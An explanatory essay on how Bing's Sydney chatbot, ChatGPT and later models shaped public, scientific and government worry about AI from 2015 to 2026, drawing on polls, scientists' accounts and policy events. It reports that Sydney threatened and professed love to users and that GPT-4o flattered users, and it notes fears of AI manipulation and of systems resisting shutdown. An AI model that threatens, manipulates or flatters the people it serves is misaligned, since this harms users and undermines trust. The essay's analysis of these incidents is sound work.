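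Sydney had almost no means of carrying out its threats. It could search the web and write replies that might upset or mislead someone, but it couldn't send an email. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, lists that among the features testers were requesting. In the same review, Microsoft acknowledged problems with live sports scores and suggested that answers about financial reports needed more source data. Such errors were probably a greater risk to an ordinary user than blackmail, but Sydney's declaration of love reached the front page of The New York Times.

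### What made Sydney behave this way

Microsoft gave two reasons for Sydney's strange behavior in its review. Conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Both are plausible because the model was trained to predict text, and in a long chat the text it continues includes the user's provocations and its own earlier replies.

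A simple calculation shows why length could matter so much. Suppose the model starts out treating its own side of the conversation as 1,000 times more likely to belong to a polite assistant than to a quarrelsome character. Suppose also that each heated exchange is twice as likely in a conversation with the quarrelsome character. By Bayes' rule, after *n* such exchanges the probability of the quarrelsome character is:

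2^*n* / (1,000 + 2^*n*)

This is 3% after five exchanges, about 50% after ten and 97% after fifteen. The numbers are invented and a real model does not follow a rule this simple, but small pushes in one direction can add up like this. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) similarly reads the chatbot in Roose's transcript as a performer accepting whatever its partner suggests. Roose had asked about dark wishes, and the chatbot described some.

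Long conversations and provocation don't fully explain Bing's threats, since ChatGPT also had long conversations with people trying to provoke it and seldom threatened them. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, the AI safety writer Holden Karnofsky guessed that Bing had received less of the training that makes chatbots polite, though he stressed that he had no inside information. Later reporting supports him. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft not to add GPT-4, its newest model, to Bing without more training.

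The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger raised a more worrying possibility in the forum post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. Bing ran on a more powerful model than ChatGPT, and he suggested that this kind of behaviour might be harder to train out of more capable models. OpenAI's own version of GPT-4, released in March 2023 after months of further training, was much calmer than Sydney. That is evidence against Hubinger's hypothesis, at least for models of that size, and for the simpler explanation that Microsoft had rushed.

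### From five questions to thirty

On 17 February, the day after Roose's conversation appeared, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. It also made the chatbot end the conversation when someone asked about its feelings or about Sydney. With the invented numbers above, a limit of five would keep the risk of a quarrel low without changing the model, and Microsoft's limit seems to have worked in much the same way.

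Microsoft began to loosen the limit within a week. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* describes one of several increases. Okemwa reports in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* that by 1 June users could have 30 exchanges per conversation and 300 per day. By then Microsoft had also opened Bing's chatbot to everyone, dropped the account requirement, and added a setting for choosing between precise, balanced and creative answers. The scare delayed long conversations by a few months but did not stop Microsoft from expanding the service.

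Microsoft had reacted more strongly to an earlier failure, quickly withdrawing its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after it began to repeat racist and sexist messages. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, as saying that Tay had forced Microsoft to work on avoiding similar mistakes. Microsoft may have kept Sydney running because the new Bing, unlike the experimental Tay, was its best chance in years to take business from Google.

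Scott also told Roose that problems like Sydney's were "impossible to discover in the lab". But Mollman reports that a user in India had posted similar replies on Microsoft's own support forum on 23 November 2022, months before the launch. A chatbot called Sydney had told the user that nobody would believe a complaint and that "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chatbot with that codename in India since late 2020. An employee who answered the post did not seem to understand the problem. If the replies were real, Sydney's strange behaviour had achieved nothing when a user reported it in November, though it caused widespread alarm after a newspaper columnist described it in February.

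Microsoft's leaders saw the episode as a reason to test in public. In an interview quoted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, chief executive Satya Nadella said the company had built a "safety harness" before the launch but that nobody could align a model with the world entirely in a laboratory. He had a point, since few testers would spend two hours questioning a chatbot about its darkest wishes. But the same argument would justify releasing almost any system early, and early release is much less acceptable when a system can cause serious damage before its makers notice.

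Sydney's effect on regulation is hard to isolate. GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development both appeared within six weeks of Roose's column, so any new concern among politicians could have come from several sources.

### A weak system with a real fault

Some people who worried about AI thought Sydney was important because it failed before it could do harm. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, called it "a warning shot" in TIME. He used the popular image of a monster behind a smiling mask, and argued that an unexpected prompt can knock the mask off. Von Hagen did not feel in danger, but he hoped that threats from a consumer product would reach people who had dismissed earlier warnings as science fiction.

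Karnofsky, who made the more careful case, thought that Bing posed no risk of a global catastrophe and was probably acting out a kind of story from its training data. He was disturbed that nobody outside the companies could explain its behavior, and that the companies themselves seemed to have little idea of what they had built. Microsoft wanted a helpful search assistant and had specialists working on its safety, but the chatbot it released threatened customers. If developers have no more control over a system that can send money or run code, the same sort of mistake could do serious harm, whether or not the system "means" what it writes.

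One objection is that ordinary training largely fixed the problem. On this view, Sydney showed that Microsoft had been careless with one product, but it is little evidence of whether developers can control such models when they take the time. Leahy's mask is also only a metaphor. A hostile reply is no more likely than a polite one to reveal a model's true nature, because Sydney and the helpful assistant were both characters that the model could produce.

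This objection is right about the threats, but training fixed less than it seemed to. Karnofsky predicted in February 2023 that Bing would become less weird and warned that this might give false reassurance. Training on human ratings did make chatbots more polite, but two years later the same kind of feedback helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. Users had recognised Sydney's threats at once, whereas many participants in Cheng and colleagues' study thought flattering responses were fair.

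## ChatGPT and public worry about AI, 2015 to 2026

Most people only read about Sydney. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, soon had a much larger audience and was fluent and polite from the start. Americans should have become calmer about AI as they got to know it if fluency reassures people, or more worried if humanlike machines arouse suspicion. Answers about AI depend heavily on wording, so polls can test this only where pollsters asked the same question before and after the release. Our World in Data notes that such long-running series are rare.

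### The jump of 2023

The best series of polls comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation. In six surveys, it asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited. The figures for two age groups come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

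| Survey | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

All six surveys, from 2021 onward, used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". Opinion had barely moved in the year before the survey of December 12 to 18, 2022, which began about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The total then rose 14 points in eight months. The surveys at the start and end of that period each had more than 11,000 respondents, so chance can't explain the rise. For the next three years the total stayed between 50% and 52%, while the models improved greatly.

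Greater awareness of AI does not seem to explain the rise in concern. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI was 26% in December 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), and 33% the following August. But people who had heard a lot were less concerned than people who had heard a little. If each group had kept its opinions and only the sizes of the groups had changed, total concern would have fallen by about a percentage point.

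Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) shows that concern rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. The second group probably included fewer regular chatbot users, yet its concern rose at least as much. This suggests that most people did not become worried by talking to ChatGPT themselves. News coverage and conversations with other people could have reached both groups.

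### Fear before fluent chatbots

Many people feared AI well before they could chat with it. In a survey published by the British Science Association in March 2016, 36% of the British public said that AI posed a threat to humanity's long-term survival. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) adds that 60% expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, and that 46% opposed giving such machines a personality.

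AlphaGo can hardly have caused these answers. Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reported the survey on 11 March, after only two of AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol. By then the polling company YouGov had collected and analysed more than 2,000 responses. Conn discussed the survey and the match together after the last game and wrote that 36% feared AI "will destroy humanity", a stronger claim than the one respondents had agreed with.

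That autumn, YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and only 5% chose robots or AI. The two results are compatible, because someone who agrees that AI is a threat when a pollster mentions nothing else may still rank it below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The level of worry in a single poll is therefore weak evidence of how worried people are, and changes in the answers to the same question over time are better evidence.

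YouGov repeated its extinction questions in January 2022 and in 2023. The table combines figures from YouGov (2022), YouGov's comparison with 2016, and YouGov (2023).

| Share of British adults | Autumn 2016 | January 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose AI as a likely cause of extinction | 5% | 7% | 17% |
| Want government plans for threats from AI | 27% | 43% | 64% |
| Want government plans for a pandemic | 73% | 84% | 87% |
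| Want government plans for nuclear war | 76% | 79% | 88% |

Nobody asked the first question before AlphaGo's victory, but the total was only 5% months later, so the match can't have raised it by more than five points. The total rose just two points over the next five years, while game-playing programs became far stronger than any human, compared with ten points in the roughly sixteen months that included ChatGPT's release.

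The link to ChatGPT is less clear for government planning, since support for AI plans rose by 16 points before ChatGPT existed. Part of that rise may be due to Covid-19, which seems to have made Britons keener on contingency plans in general. Support for pandemic plans also rose, by 11 points, over the same period. But between 2022 and 2023, support for AI plans rose by 21 points, far more than for the other two threats.

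The 2023 poll is harder to interpret because it came just after leading AI researchers and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov linked the rise to the warnings in the news. About one in ten people still considered an extinction event likely in their lifetime, the same as the year before.

### Eight years between two American polls

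The most direct American evidence on public worry about existential risk from AI comes from two telephone polls by Monmouth University. In April 2015, 44% of respondents were very or somewhat worried that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In January 2023, 55% were, and the share who were very worried had risen from 16% to 25% (Monmouth University, 2023).

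Both polls interviewed modest samples, of 1,005 and 805 people, so the 11-point rise could partly be luck. Monmouth gives the 2023 poll a margin of error of 5.7 points, which allows for the way it drew and weighted the sample. For 2015 it gives 3.1 points without this allowance. A simple random sample of 805 people would have a margin of about 3.5 points, so the allowance multiplied the margin by about 1.65. Applying the same factor to 2015 gives about 5.1 points. The margin for the difference between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of the squared margins:

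√(5.7² + 5.1²) ≈ 7.6

Existential worry therefore very likely increased, probably by about 3 to 19 points.

Other opinions hardly changed. In 2015, 42% thought AI would do more harm than good, and 72% expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy. In 2023, the figures were 41% and 73%. Another company had asked the question about harm and good in 1987, when a similar share, 39%, expected more harm. However, the share who expected more good than harm fell from 20% in 1987 to 9% in 2023.

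Monmouth found in 2023, as it had in 2015, that people who followed AI news and people who didn't were similarly worried. If news about ChatGPT had caused the extra worry, those who followed AI news should have been more worried. This is only weak evidence against an effect of the news, because many people who follow it closely are enthusiasts, and headlines also reach people who would say they have heard little. But it fits Pew's finding that concern rose among both attentive and inattentive people.

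A bigger problem is that the first Monmouth poll came eleven months before AlphaGo beat Lee, and the rise could have happened at any time in the eight years after that poll. American surveys from those years do not show when it did. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists a 2017 poll in which 50% agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. In a 2018 poll by the Brookings Institution, 32% called AI a threat to humans.

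In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of Oxford University. They asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. AI Impacts reports that 12% expected the result to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction, and another 22% expected it to be bad on balance. The 2017 and 2018 figures range from 12% to 50% because the questions differ, so they can't show a trend.

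When the Center for the Governance of AI asked Americans whether AI needs careful management, 83% agreed in 2018 and 91% agreed in preliminary results from early 2023. AI Impacts warns that the 2023 results may not be representative, and agreement was already so high in 2018 that it had little room to grow. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, which surveyed Americans in 2021 and 2023, also found that they felt more threatened by AI in 2023. Together with Pew's series, this makes it likely that much of the increase in worry came after 2021, but not that ChatGPT's fluency caused it.

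### Other explanations for the jump

Between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023, Microsoft's Sydney chatbot threatened users, OpenAI released GPT-4, and prominent researchers signed open letters to call for a pause in AI development and warn of extinction. Journalists covered these events heavily, as well as predictions that chatbots would replace office workers. Each of these could have worried people, and all followed from the same rapid progress that made the chatbots fluent.

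Sydney matters most to the dispute about appearance because, if it caused the jump, then visible strangeness rather than ordinary fluency alarmed the public. Two polls listed by AI Impacts give a rough test. In late January 2023, before Sydney's outbursts, YouGov found that 36% of Americans thought programs that generate text were bad for society and 13% thought they were good. In May, after Sydney, GPT-4 and the call for a pause, the figures were 34% and 19%. The samples were too small to rule out a change of a few points, but opinion of chatbots evidently didn't fall sharply after one of them became hostile.

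Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, asked Americans in April how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and 27% answered "not at all". When it asked again in early June, days after the extinction warning, 24% did. Pollsters detected no large shift in the weeks after either Sydney or the warning, so the jump in Pew's series probably built up from many events.

The polls support a limited version of the claim that fluent chatbots made people worry. Public concern rose in the months when these chatbots became widely known, and it rose more than it had during the years of superhuman game-playing programs. But no poll can separate the effect of ChatGPT's fluency from the effects of its usefulness and reach, and a program with the same abilities but a stiff, mechanical style might have caused as much concern.

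Poll results may also depend on how pollsters describe AI. In January 2023, Monmouth described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves" just before asking whether it would do more harm or good, and only 9% expected more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that description, and 48% expected more good. The second poll also offered more answers and used an online sample, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description may have made respondents imagine hostile machines. That would fit Seth Herd's view that people become more suspicious of AI when they see it as a mind.

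### Since 2023

After that, concern in Pew's series neither faded nor kept growing, which neither side had predicted. It should have faded if people were getting used to fluent chatbots, and kept growing if it depended on how human the machines seemed. The series could miss some changes because the question is about the balance between excitement and worry, so someone who becomes both more excited and more worried may give the same answer as before.

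Other series show a dip and a recovery. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Worry about extinction followed a similar path at first. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The marketing website MarketingProfs gives the figure for late 2024 as 36%, and YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. Growing familiarity with chatbots could explain the decline after 2023, but it explains the recovery less well, since people had had even more time to get used to them by then.

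Pew's flat total also combines two opposite trends. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Year-to-year changes are less certain for a single age group than for the whole sample, but Gallup found the same trend among adults under 30. The share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

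Jobs probably explain much of this. Pew found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% in 2024. Young adults were also the age group most likely to think AI would be bad for society and for them personally. They largely expected it to make human connection and creativity harder. Most said they used chatbots, so familiarity had not reassured them.

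### Outside the United States

The rise in 2023 was international. The polling company Ipsos asked people in 24 countries in December 2021 and again in 2023 whether products and services that use AI made them nervous. The average share who said yes rose by 12 percentage points, more than any other measure in the survey (*Australians most nervous globally about AI*). Across all 31 countries in the 2023 survey, however, slightly more people were excited (54%) than nervous (52%). Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* calls the introduction of ChatGPT an "earthquake" and reports that attitudes have changed little since. The surveys were eighteen months apart, so the company's explanation has the same weakness as the American evidence.

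Countries still differ widely. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that a median of 34% of people across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that the United States and Italy had the highest figures, at about half, and South Korea the lowest, at 16%. South Koreans were also calmer than people in other rich countries in 2019, three years after the "AlphaGo shock", so neither a famous alien program nor several years of fluent chatbots had left them especially worried.

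Such differences predate ChatGPT. Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot* reports a 2019 poll that asked people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm their country over the next twenty years. In France, 51.8% answered "mostly harm", compared with 47.7% in the United States and 9.4% in China, the lowest share of any country. In 2021 the Lloyd's Register Foundation found that 28% of people worldwide expected AI to mostly harm and 39% expected it to mostly help.

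People in all these countries had seen AI win at Go, and in nearly all of them they could later talk to a fluent chatbot. If either kind of system had a strong effect on everyone, the national figures should be closer together. As with the newspaper coverage of AlphaGo, local conditions and older beliefs about technology seem to matter at least as much as the kind of system.

### What people worry about

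Most people worry about AI's effect on jobs. Pew's 2026 survey found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% two years earlier. Quinnipiac University (2026) recorded a faster rise on a similar question, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In Britain, King's College London found that 57% expected widespread unemployment and 22% thought AI would destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. But many people expect the losses to fall on somebody else. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 62% of Americans thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22% of those with a job were very or fairly worried about their own.

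Some other common worries are more about what humanlike AI can do. In YouGov's June 2025 poll of Americans, 63% were very concerned about misleading video and audio made with AI. Half were very concerned that people would become more dependent on technology, and 46% that people would spend less time together in person. Only 16% were very concerned about the end of the human race. The protests over GPT-4o's retirement suggest that the fear of dependence is reasonable.

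Fear of losing control of AI is also common when pollsters mention it, but it predates ChatGPT. AI Impacts lists a poll from 2020 or 2021 in which 67% of Americans were concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 67% said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people couldn't ultimately control. The questions were worded differently, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it gives no sign that ChatGPT introduced the idea. When Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans in 2018 which problems with AI mattered most, AI systems that fail badly or have the wrong goals ranked low, behind surveillance and cyberattacks.

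*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 American voters. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all those surveyed thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely gave priority to other issues.

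This may be less irrational than it sounds. A voter can think that extinction is likely in some distant century, or that no politician could prevent it. Some people may also say yes to a pollster without having thought about the matter. In the Rethink Priorities survey of April 2023, 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, but only 9% thought it was that likely within ten. In the same survey, 72% said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI's effects.

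Public concern about AI has since grown somewhat. GZERO Media (2026) reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That put it ahead of immigration and energy security. Respondents in this survey were thinking about the future and could name more than two concerns, which may explain much of the difference from Jain's 6%.

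### Whether chatbot users worry less

People who use AI regularly think better of it. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, about a third of Americans used AI tools at least weekly. Of these, 51% expected AI to affect society positively and 27% negatively. Among all Americans the figures were 26% and 47%, which implies about 14% and 56% among those who used AI less often or never. Similarly, Pew's international survey found that in many countries, people who are online almost constantly are less concerned about AI.

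These figures fit the false-reassurance argument, but they would look the same if people who already liked AI were more willing to use it. People who relied on technology were less afraid of AI even before fluent chatbots existed. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 36% of those who relied on technology a great deal worried that AI could threaten human existence, compared with 56% of those who did not rely on it at all. Education may explain part of that gap, since college graduates worried much less than people who had not gone beyond high school.

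People who know more about AI are not always calmer about it, either. In a late 2024 poll reported by MarketingProfs, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it might end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. This group was probably a small part of the sample of 1,110, and people are poor judges of their own knowledge. But the result counts against the idea that only people who don't understand AI fear it. Among young Americans, use of AI and worry about it have also grown together.

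Polls are an uncertain guide to what people do with a chatbot's replies. In December 2025, YouGov found that 72% of Britons would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval and 75% were concerned it could threaten humanity, although 34% used it frequently. Only 21% of New Zealanders told Ipsos that they trusted AI's output enough not to double-check it. In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, nearly a third of participants never opened an ordinary website to check an answer.

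## How fluent models moved scientists and governments in 2023

Three well-known scientists who became alarmed about AI in 2023 explained their reasons at length, giving detail that polls rarely capture. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped invent the methods behind modern AI and shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, won a Pulitzer Prize for a book about how a mind could arise from mindless parts. All three cited what language models could do, though fluent prose was only part of what impressed them.

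### Hinton's joke

Hinton used to think machines would need 30 to 50 years to overtake people. He also said it would be a long time before AI could explain why a joke is funny. Then he made up a joke and tried it on PaLM, a Google language model, which explained it clearly. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* describes this as one of two moments that changed his mind. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years.

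Explaining one joke is a small test, and PaLM's training data presumably included discussions of many similar jokes. But PaLM could pass only by identifying what made the joke funny, however well or badly it worded the explanation. AlphaGo could not have taken the test, because it only played Go.

Hinton's other moment concerned how digital systems share knowledge. In a talk reported by Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said that when one copy of a model learns something, all the others know it. Engineers can run many copies on different data, combine the adjustments that each makes to its internal numbers, and give every copy the result. People mostly have to talk, which transmits about 39 bits per second. Suppose a model has 100 billion internal numbers of 16 bits each, or 1.6 trillion bits in all. The times needed to send it at the speed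 of speech and over a fast data-centre connection are:

1.6 × 10¹² bits ÷ 39 bits per second ≈ 1,300 years

1.6 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 16 seconds

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because speakers rely on much that their listeners already know. The advantage is still large, though, and it does not depend on fluency. In 2018, OpenAI's Dota 2 bots were already pooling experience from thousands of simultaneous games. Copies that share skill at one video game are less alarming than copies that share much of what people have written. This may be why Hinton found the argument so forceful only after he had seen how much knowledge language models contained.

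Hinton also thought language could be used to do harm. He warned that models could learn to manipulate people from novels and Machiavelli, and that a system able to persuade people would not need to operate machinery itself. Around the same time, he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months. He made his remark about English-speaking aliens in the same interview, though a conversation in English had helped him notice them.

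### Bengio's search for failures

Bengio changed his mind more slowly. He recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of losing control of superhuman AI and understood its argument, but still believed that AI research was on a good path. He expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened.

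When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed. The model had mastered language, which he had not expected, and it usually produced at least "the appearance of reasoning". GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, probably because of more computing power, longer training and better data rather than any fundamental change in design. Bengio had spent over two years on a method for teaching neural networks to reason deliberately, which he considered the main ability they lacked. If larger models were already narrowing that gap, and a method like his could close the rest, human-level AI might be near. He changed his estimate for its arrival to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

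This account is evidence against the idea that the chatbot's charm persuaded him. He first tried to break the chatbot, then judged its progress against his own research, which an ordinary user could not have done. But he wrote the account several months later, and TIME described his reaction on encountering ChatGPT as "visceral". Either way, he measured progress by language and reasoning, and his account mentions no game-playing program.

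Bengio had other reasons too. He repeated Hinton's point about copying, and he realised that someone could adapt a harmless chatbot for malicious purposes at almost no cost. A program called AutoGPT, he noted, could already turn a chatbot into an agent that acted on the internet. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make such an agent controllable.

### Hofstadter's two reversals

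In June 2022, Hofstadter called OpenAI's GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and a colleague had asked it what fried eggs eat for breakfast, and it answered that they typically eat toast and fruit. He thought people overrated the model because they asked it easy questions. He believed machine consciousness was at least decades away.

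A year later Hofstadter told Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that he was terrified. The newer chatbots still produced some nonsense, but most of what they wrote was coherent. He had long held that symbols have meaning if they track things in the world consistently over a long time. By that standard he now had to grant the chatbots some meaning, and therefore some ideas, thinking and consciousness. He feared that AI would soon be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches.

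His fear began before chatbots. In the same interview he listed the chess and Go programs that had beaten champions, then machine translation, and only then fluent answers and poetry. As early as 2014, two years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, he had told a group of Google engineers that he was terrified. A program that imitated Chopin well enough to fool many of the music teachers and students in an audience had upset him most. Deep Blue, which won at chess by unhuman means, disturbed him less. Its victory had made him doubt his predictions, but he also wrote that it merely showed chess to be more mechanical than people had thought.

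Repeated exposure later made Hofstadter more sceptical of chatbots' fluent talk about having a self, and it no longer persuaded him. Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* reprints a letter, apparently from 2025, in which Hofstadter answers a reader who believed chatbots had become conscious. He had received dozens of similar messages, and the chatbots' writing about their inner lives seemed to him like recycled science fiction. He warned the reader about the "Eliza effect", the tendency to find a mind behind a computer's words, named after a simple chatbot of the 1960s. He did not withdraw his fear that machines would overtake people.

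These three are famous partly because they changed their minds, so they are not a fair sample. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, remained unworried about extinction. So did Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and Hofstadter's former student. AI Impacts surveys a broader group, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction, stayed at 5%. The typical researcher therefore seems to have begun to expect such machines sooner, without thinking a disastrous outcome more likely.

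### The two open letters

The first public appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. That limit connects the appeal to chatbots, since GPT-4 is a language model. Bengio, who signed the letter, told WNYC Studios that the unexpectedly rapid rise in the abilities of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 had prompted it.

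More than 27,000 people had signed the letter by early May, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk signed it and founded a new AI company, xAI, in the same month. Hinton did not sign, because he thought competition between companies and countries made a halt unrealistic. The letter mainly affected the public debate. Within days of its publication, a reporter at the White House asked about Eliezer Yudkowsky's stronger demand to shut down all large training runs.

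On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Obsolete notes that Hinton and Bengio were the first signatories, followed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the heads of other leading laboratories. The statement does not mention chatbots, so its connection to fluent models is mainly through the two scientists. It also contained no specific policy demand, so executives could easily sign it while their companies kept building larger models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it that September in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

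### The senator's cloned voice

American politicians were already paying attention. Claims Journal (2023) reported that Vice President Kamala Harris was due to meet the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May to discuss the risks of their technology.

On 16 May Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI with a recording that imitated his voice. ChatGPT had written the remarks, and a separate program trained on his speeches had read them aloud. Connecticut Public's *A leader in artificial intelligence is urging Congress to regulate it* (2023) includes him telling the audience that neither the voice nor the words were his. In a transcript published by AssemblyAI, he says that GPT and similar tools had fascinated the public for months, which is good evidence that chatbots prompted the hearing.

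The recording frightened people for good reason. Blumenthal asked what would have happened if the voice had endorsed Ukraine's surrender, and anyone who had believed the voice was real knew that such a forgery could work. His next example was less convincing. He had asked ChatGPT why it chose those themes, and it replied that he had a strong record on consumer protection and civil rights. He called this "apparent reasoning" pretty impressive, but a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not describe how it produced the text.

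In May Senator Blumenthal warned of disinformation, fraud, harassment and housing discrimination, and said job losses were perhaps his biggest nightmare. In July, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he added engineered viruses, systems that resist being switched off and human extinction. He said people around the country kept telling him AI was "scary", and he proposed a new agency and licences for companies doing high-risk work.

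In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a framework for a law on AI. In *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, Blumenthal said that regulation was certain and the only question was "how soon and what". Congress has still not created the proposed agency or licences.

### The executive order and the Bletchley summit

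On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden acted without Congress by signing an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold exceeded the estimated training compute of every model then available, so the requirement applied to future systems.

Chatbots were one of several influences on Biden's executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said the president had seen AI-made pictures of himself and his dog, bad poetry written by AI, and a demonstration of voice cloning. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said the film gave him more to worry about. Six years earlier, Yudkowsky had said that a film might set off a panic about AI. The order was more measured than that, and much of it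 covered ordinary matters such as privacy, discrimination and fraud. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened an international summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's background paper gave the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples of the systems to be discussed. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

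The more durable result was a new kind of public body. Britain turned a taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests new models, and the United States announced its own institute. Both survived changes of government, though the British one was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. At the 2025 summit in Paris, the French hosts gave much more attention to investment than earlier hosts had, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

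### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The best evidence that chatbots changed policy comes from the European Union, because a law was already halfway through its legislature when ChatGPT appeared. Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its use. Software that screened job applicants could face strict duties, while a spam filter would not. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2023), chatbots counted as limited risk and faced only light transparency requirements. The proposal had no suitable category for a model that might write poems in one product and screen applicants in another.

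In the autumn of 2022 the Council, which represents the member governments, thought it too early to regulate such models. Then two German members of the European Parliament gave speeches that ChatGPT had drafted. In March 2023, Politico's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* reported that the chatbot had forced rule-makers to rework their plans. Firstpost reports that the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, proposed duties for general-purpose AI that were not in the Commission's text. In April, members postponed a committee vote because of systems "such as ChatGPT", according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. Tudorache told Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023) that "the reality has changed since the fall".

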